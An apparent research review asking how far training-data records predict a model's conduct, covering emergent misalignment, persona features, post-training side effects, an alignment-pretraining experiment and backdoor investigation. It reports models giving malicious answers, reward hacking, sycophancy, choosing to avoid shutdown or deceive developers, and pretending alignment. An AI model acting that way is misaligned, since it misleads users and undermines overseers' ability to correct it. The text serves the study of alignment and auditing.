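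Larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports highly consistent training across 50 runs of models with up to 410 million parameters, apart from a few outliers. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly even when only the starting weights differed. These studies mostly measured average performance, and the rare failures that an auditor looks for may remain unpredictable for longer as models grow.

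### Behaviour that no document taught

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model got higher scores for wrong answers but had no bad examples to copy.

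One leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, and that fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes one of these characters dominant. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that seems to represent a "toxic persona", and could increase or reduce misalignment by adjusting it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* reports that blocking a set of such features throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random features left it at 27.5%.

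If this explanation is right, the misbehaviour draws on text in the pretraining corpus, and an auditor with a good record might be able to find that text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried a similar search in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with fewer than 1% after fine-tuning on good advice. They identified internal features that caused the change and searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those features most. The models' own pretraining data isn't public, so the documents came from an open corpus. The search found stories about villains, domination and harmful plans.

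Yet fine-tuning a model on those documents didn't reliably make it misaligned. It became misaligned when the researchers used a language model to turn the same content into instructions and responses, then fine-tuned on those. An auditor who found the villain stories would have found something relevant, but couldn't have predicted their effect on a model from their content. A developer also couldn't simply remove all stories with villains, because that would remove much of the world's fiction.

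Researchers also disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike (2026)* describes it as holding across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, although nobody has settled why it happens. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* found it brittle. Misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but most of that quick recovery depended on differences in answer length. This brittleness makes the effect less alarming as a general tendency, but if a detail like answer length can determine whether a model recovers, an auditor will find it very hard to predict the outcome from a list of documents.

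#### Post-training

Emergent misalignment arises in post-training, which a pretraining record doesn't cover. Other post-training methods also have side effects that would be hard to foresee from their data. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that encourage a model to give similar answers to related prompts. They applied them to 108 models that had been deliberately given various faults. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating), but it increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These methods rely largely on the model's own answers, so a developer would have few outside documents to record.

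Post-training can also make a problem harder to detect. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* reports on misaligned OpenAI models that were trained further on harmless examples. Their answers on standard tests improved with more examples. But when their instructions set up a coding task, some answers were still misaligned even after the longest training.

A developer could extend the record to post-training by committing to the examples, the programs that compute rewards and the model's own outputs during training. Investigators would then have much better evidence, but they would still have to work out what the model learned.

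### How far documents predict conduct

The choice of pretraining documents changes how a model behaves. The most direct evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in the material about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

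The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to only some of the scenarios.

| Material about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
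|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training before post-training gave most of the benefit. An auditor could therefore learn something about how a model is likely to behave by checking how its corpus portrays AI.

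The same experiment shows that such a prediction can easily fail. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made the most misaligned choices before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. An auditor who had only the two corpora would probably have ranked these models in the wrong order. The test measures which of two written options a model picks, and an agent doing a real task might act differently.

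Other experiments support limited predictions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods (2026)* used an artificial dataset and varied the share of misaligned responses in pretraining from about a third to 100%. On the hardest task, the rate at which later misalignment spread to other areas rose from 7% to 15% as that share increased. On the easiest task, the rate barely changed.

Chang and colleagues found that the corpus explained about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked on a model, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 70%. The pretraining run explained another third. When they compared two corpora using one model from each, the result contradicted the comparison of averages over all six models per corpus 23.4% of the time. A data record is therefore better evidence about the average of the models that could be trained on a corpus than about the one a customer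 will use.

Measurements of the model can add information that the documents don't provide. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment? (2026)* found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers were afterwards.

### Data records as evidence about goals

Choi and colleagues argue in detail for certifying training data as a way to judge a model's capabilities and risks. They don't claim that certification would reveal the model's goals. They compare outside verification to Apple's checks of apps for malicious code. This comparison slightly overstates what a data audit can do, because Apple can examine the app itself, while a data auditor examines only the model's training data.

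Tice and colleagues come closer to an argument about goals. If pretraining gives a model a tendency to act well or badly, and some of it survives post-training, then a true record of the corpus is evidence about that tendency.

*Alignment midtraining for animals (2026)* points out that by the time post-training begins, a model has read many examples of well-behaved chatbots, but also many warnings about misaligned future AI systems. It could learn to play an aligned assistant or one that only pretends to be aligned, and both would fit what it has read. If both also gave the same answers during post-training, that training would not favour the aligned one. Two developers could then train models with different goals on identical, fully verified corpora. The experiments with random seeds show similar differences in refusals, but goals are much harder to measure.

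#### After something goes wrong

A record is more useful for investigating a known problem than for predicting how a model will behave. If a search of the corpus finds no source for a backdoor, investigators can turn to post-training, though indirect poisoning remains possible. The record should also deter insiders, because an employee who adds poisoned documents can't secretly remove them later.

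The developer can also repair the model by removing the suspect documents and retraining. If the record includes the order of the data, the developer can restart from the last checkpoint before the first of those documents, which may save much of the compute. The repaired model would still need new safety tests. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which models whose pretraining differed only in the last 1% of tokens refused different requests after identical post-training.

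Comparisons between models trained with and without certain documents also depend on accurate records. Tice and colleagues could attribute the difference in their results to material about AI because they knew exactly how their corpora differed. Such tests take a lot of computation, about 20,000 processor-hours for each of their runs, so they trained only one model per corpus. A rise from 45% to 51% might therefore be due to chance, although a fall from 45% to 9% is too large for that. In the jailbreak experiments, using three pretraining runs per corpus instead of one cut the typical error from 3.4 percentage points to 2.0.
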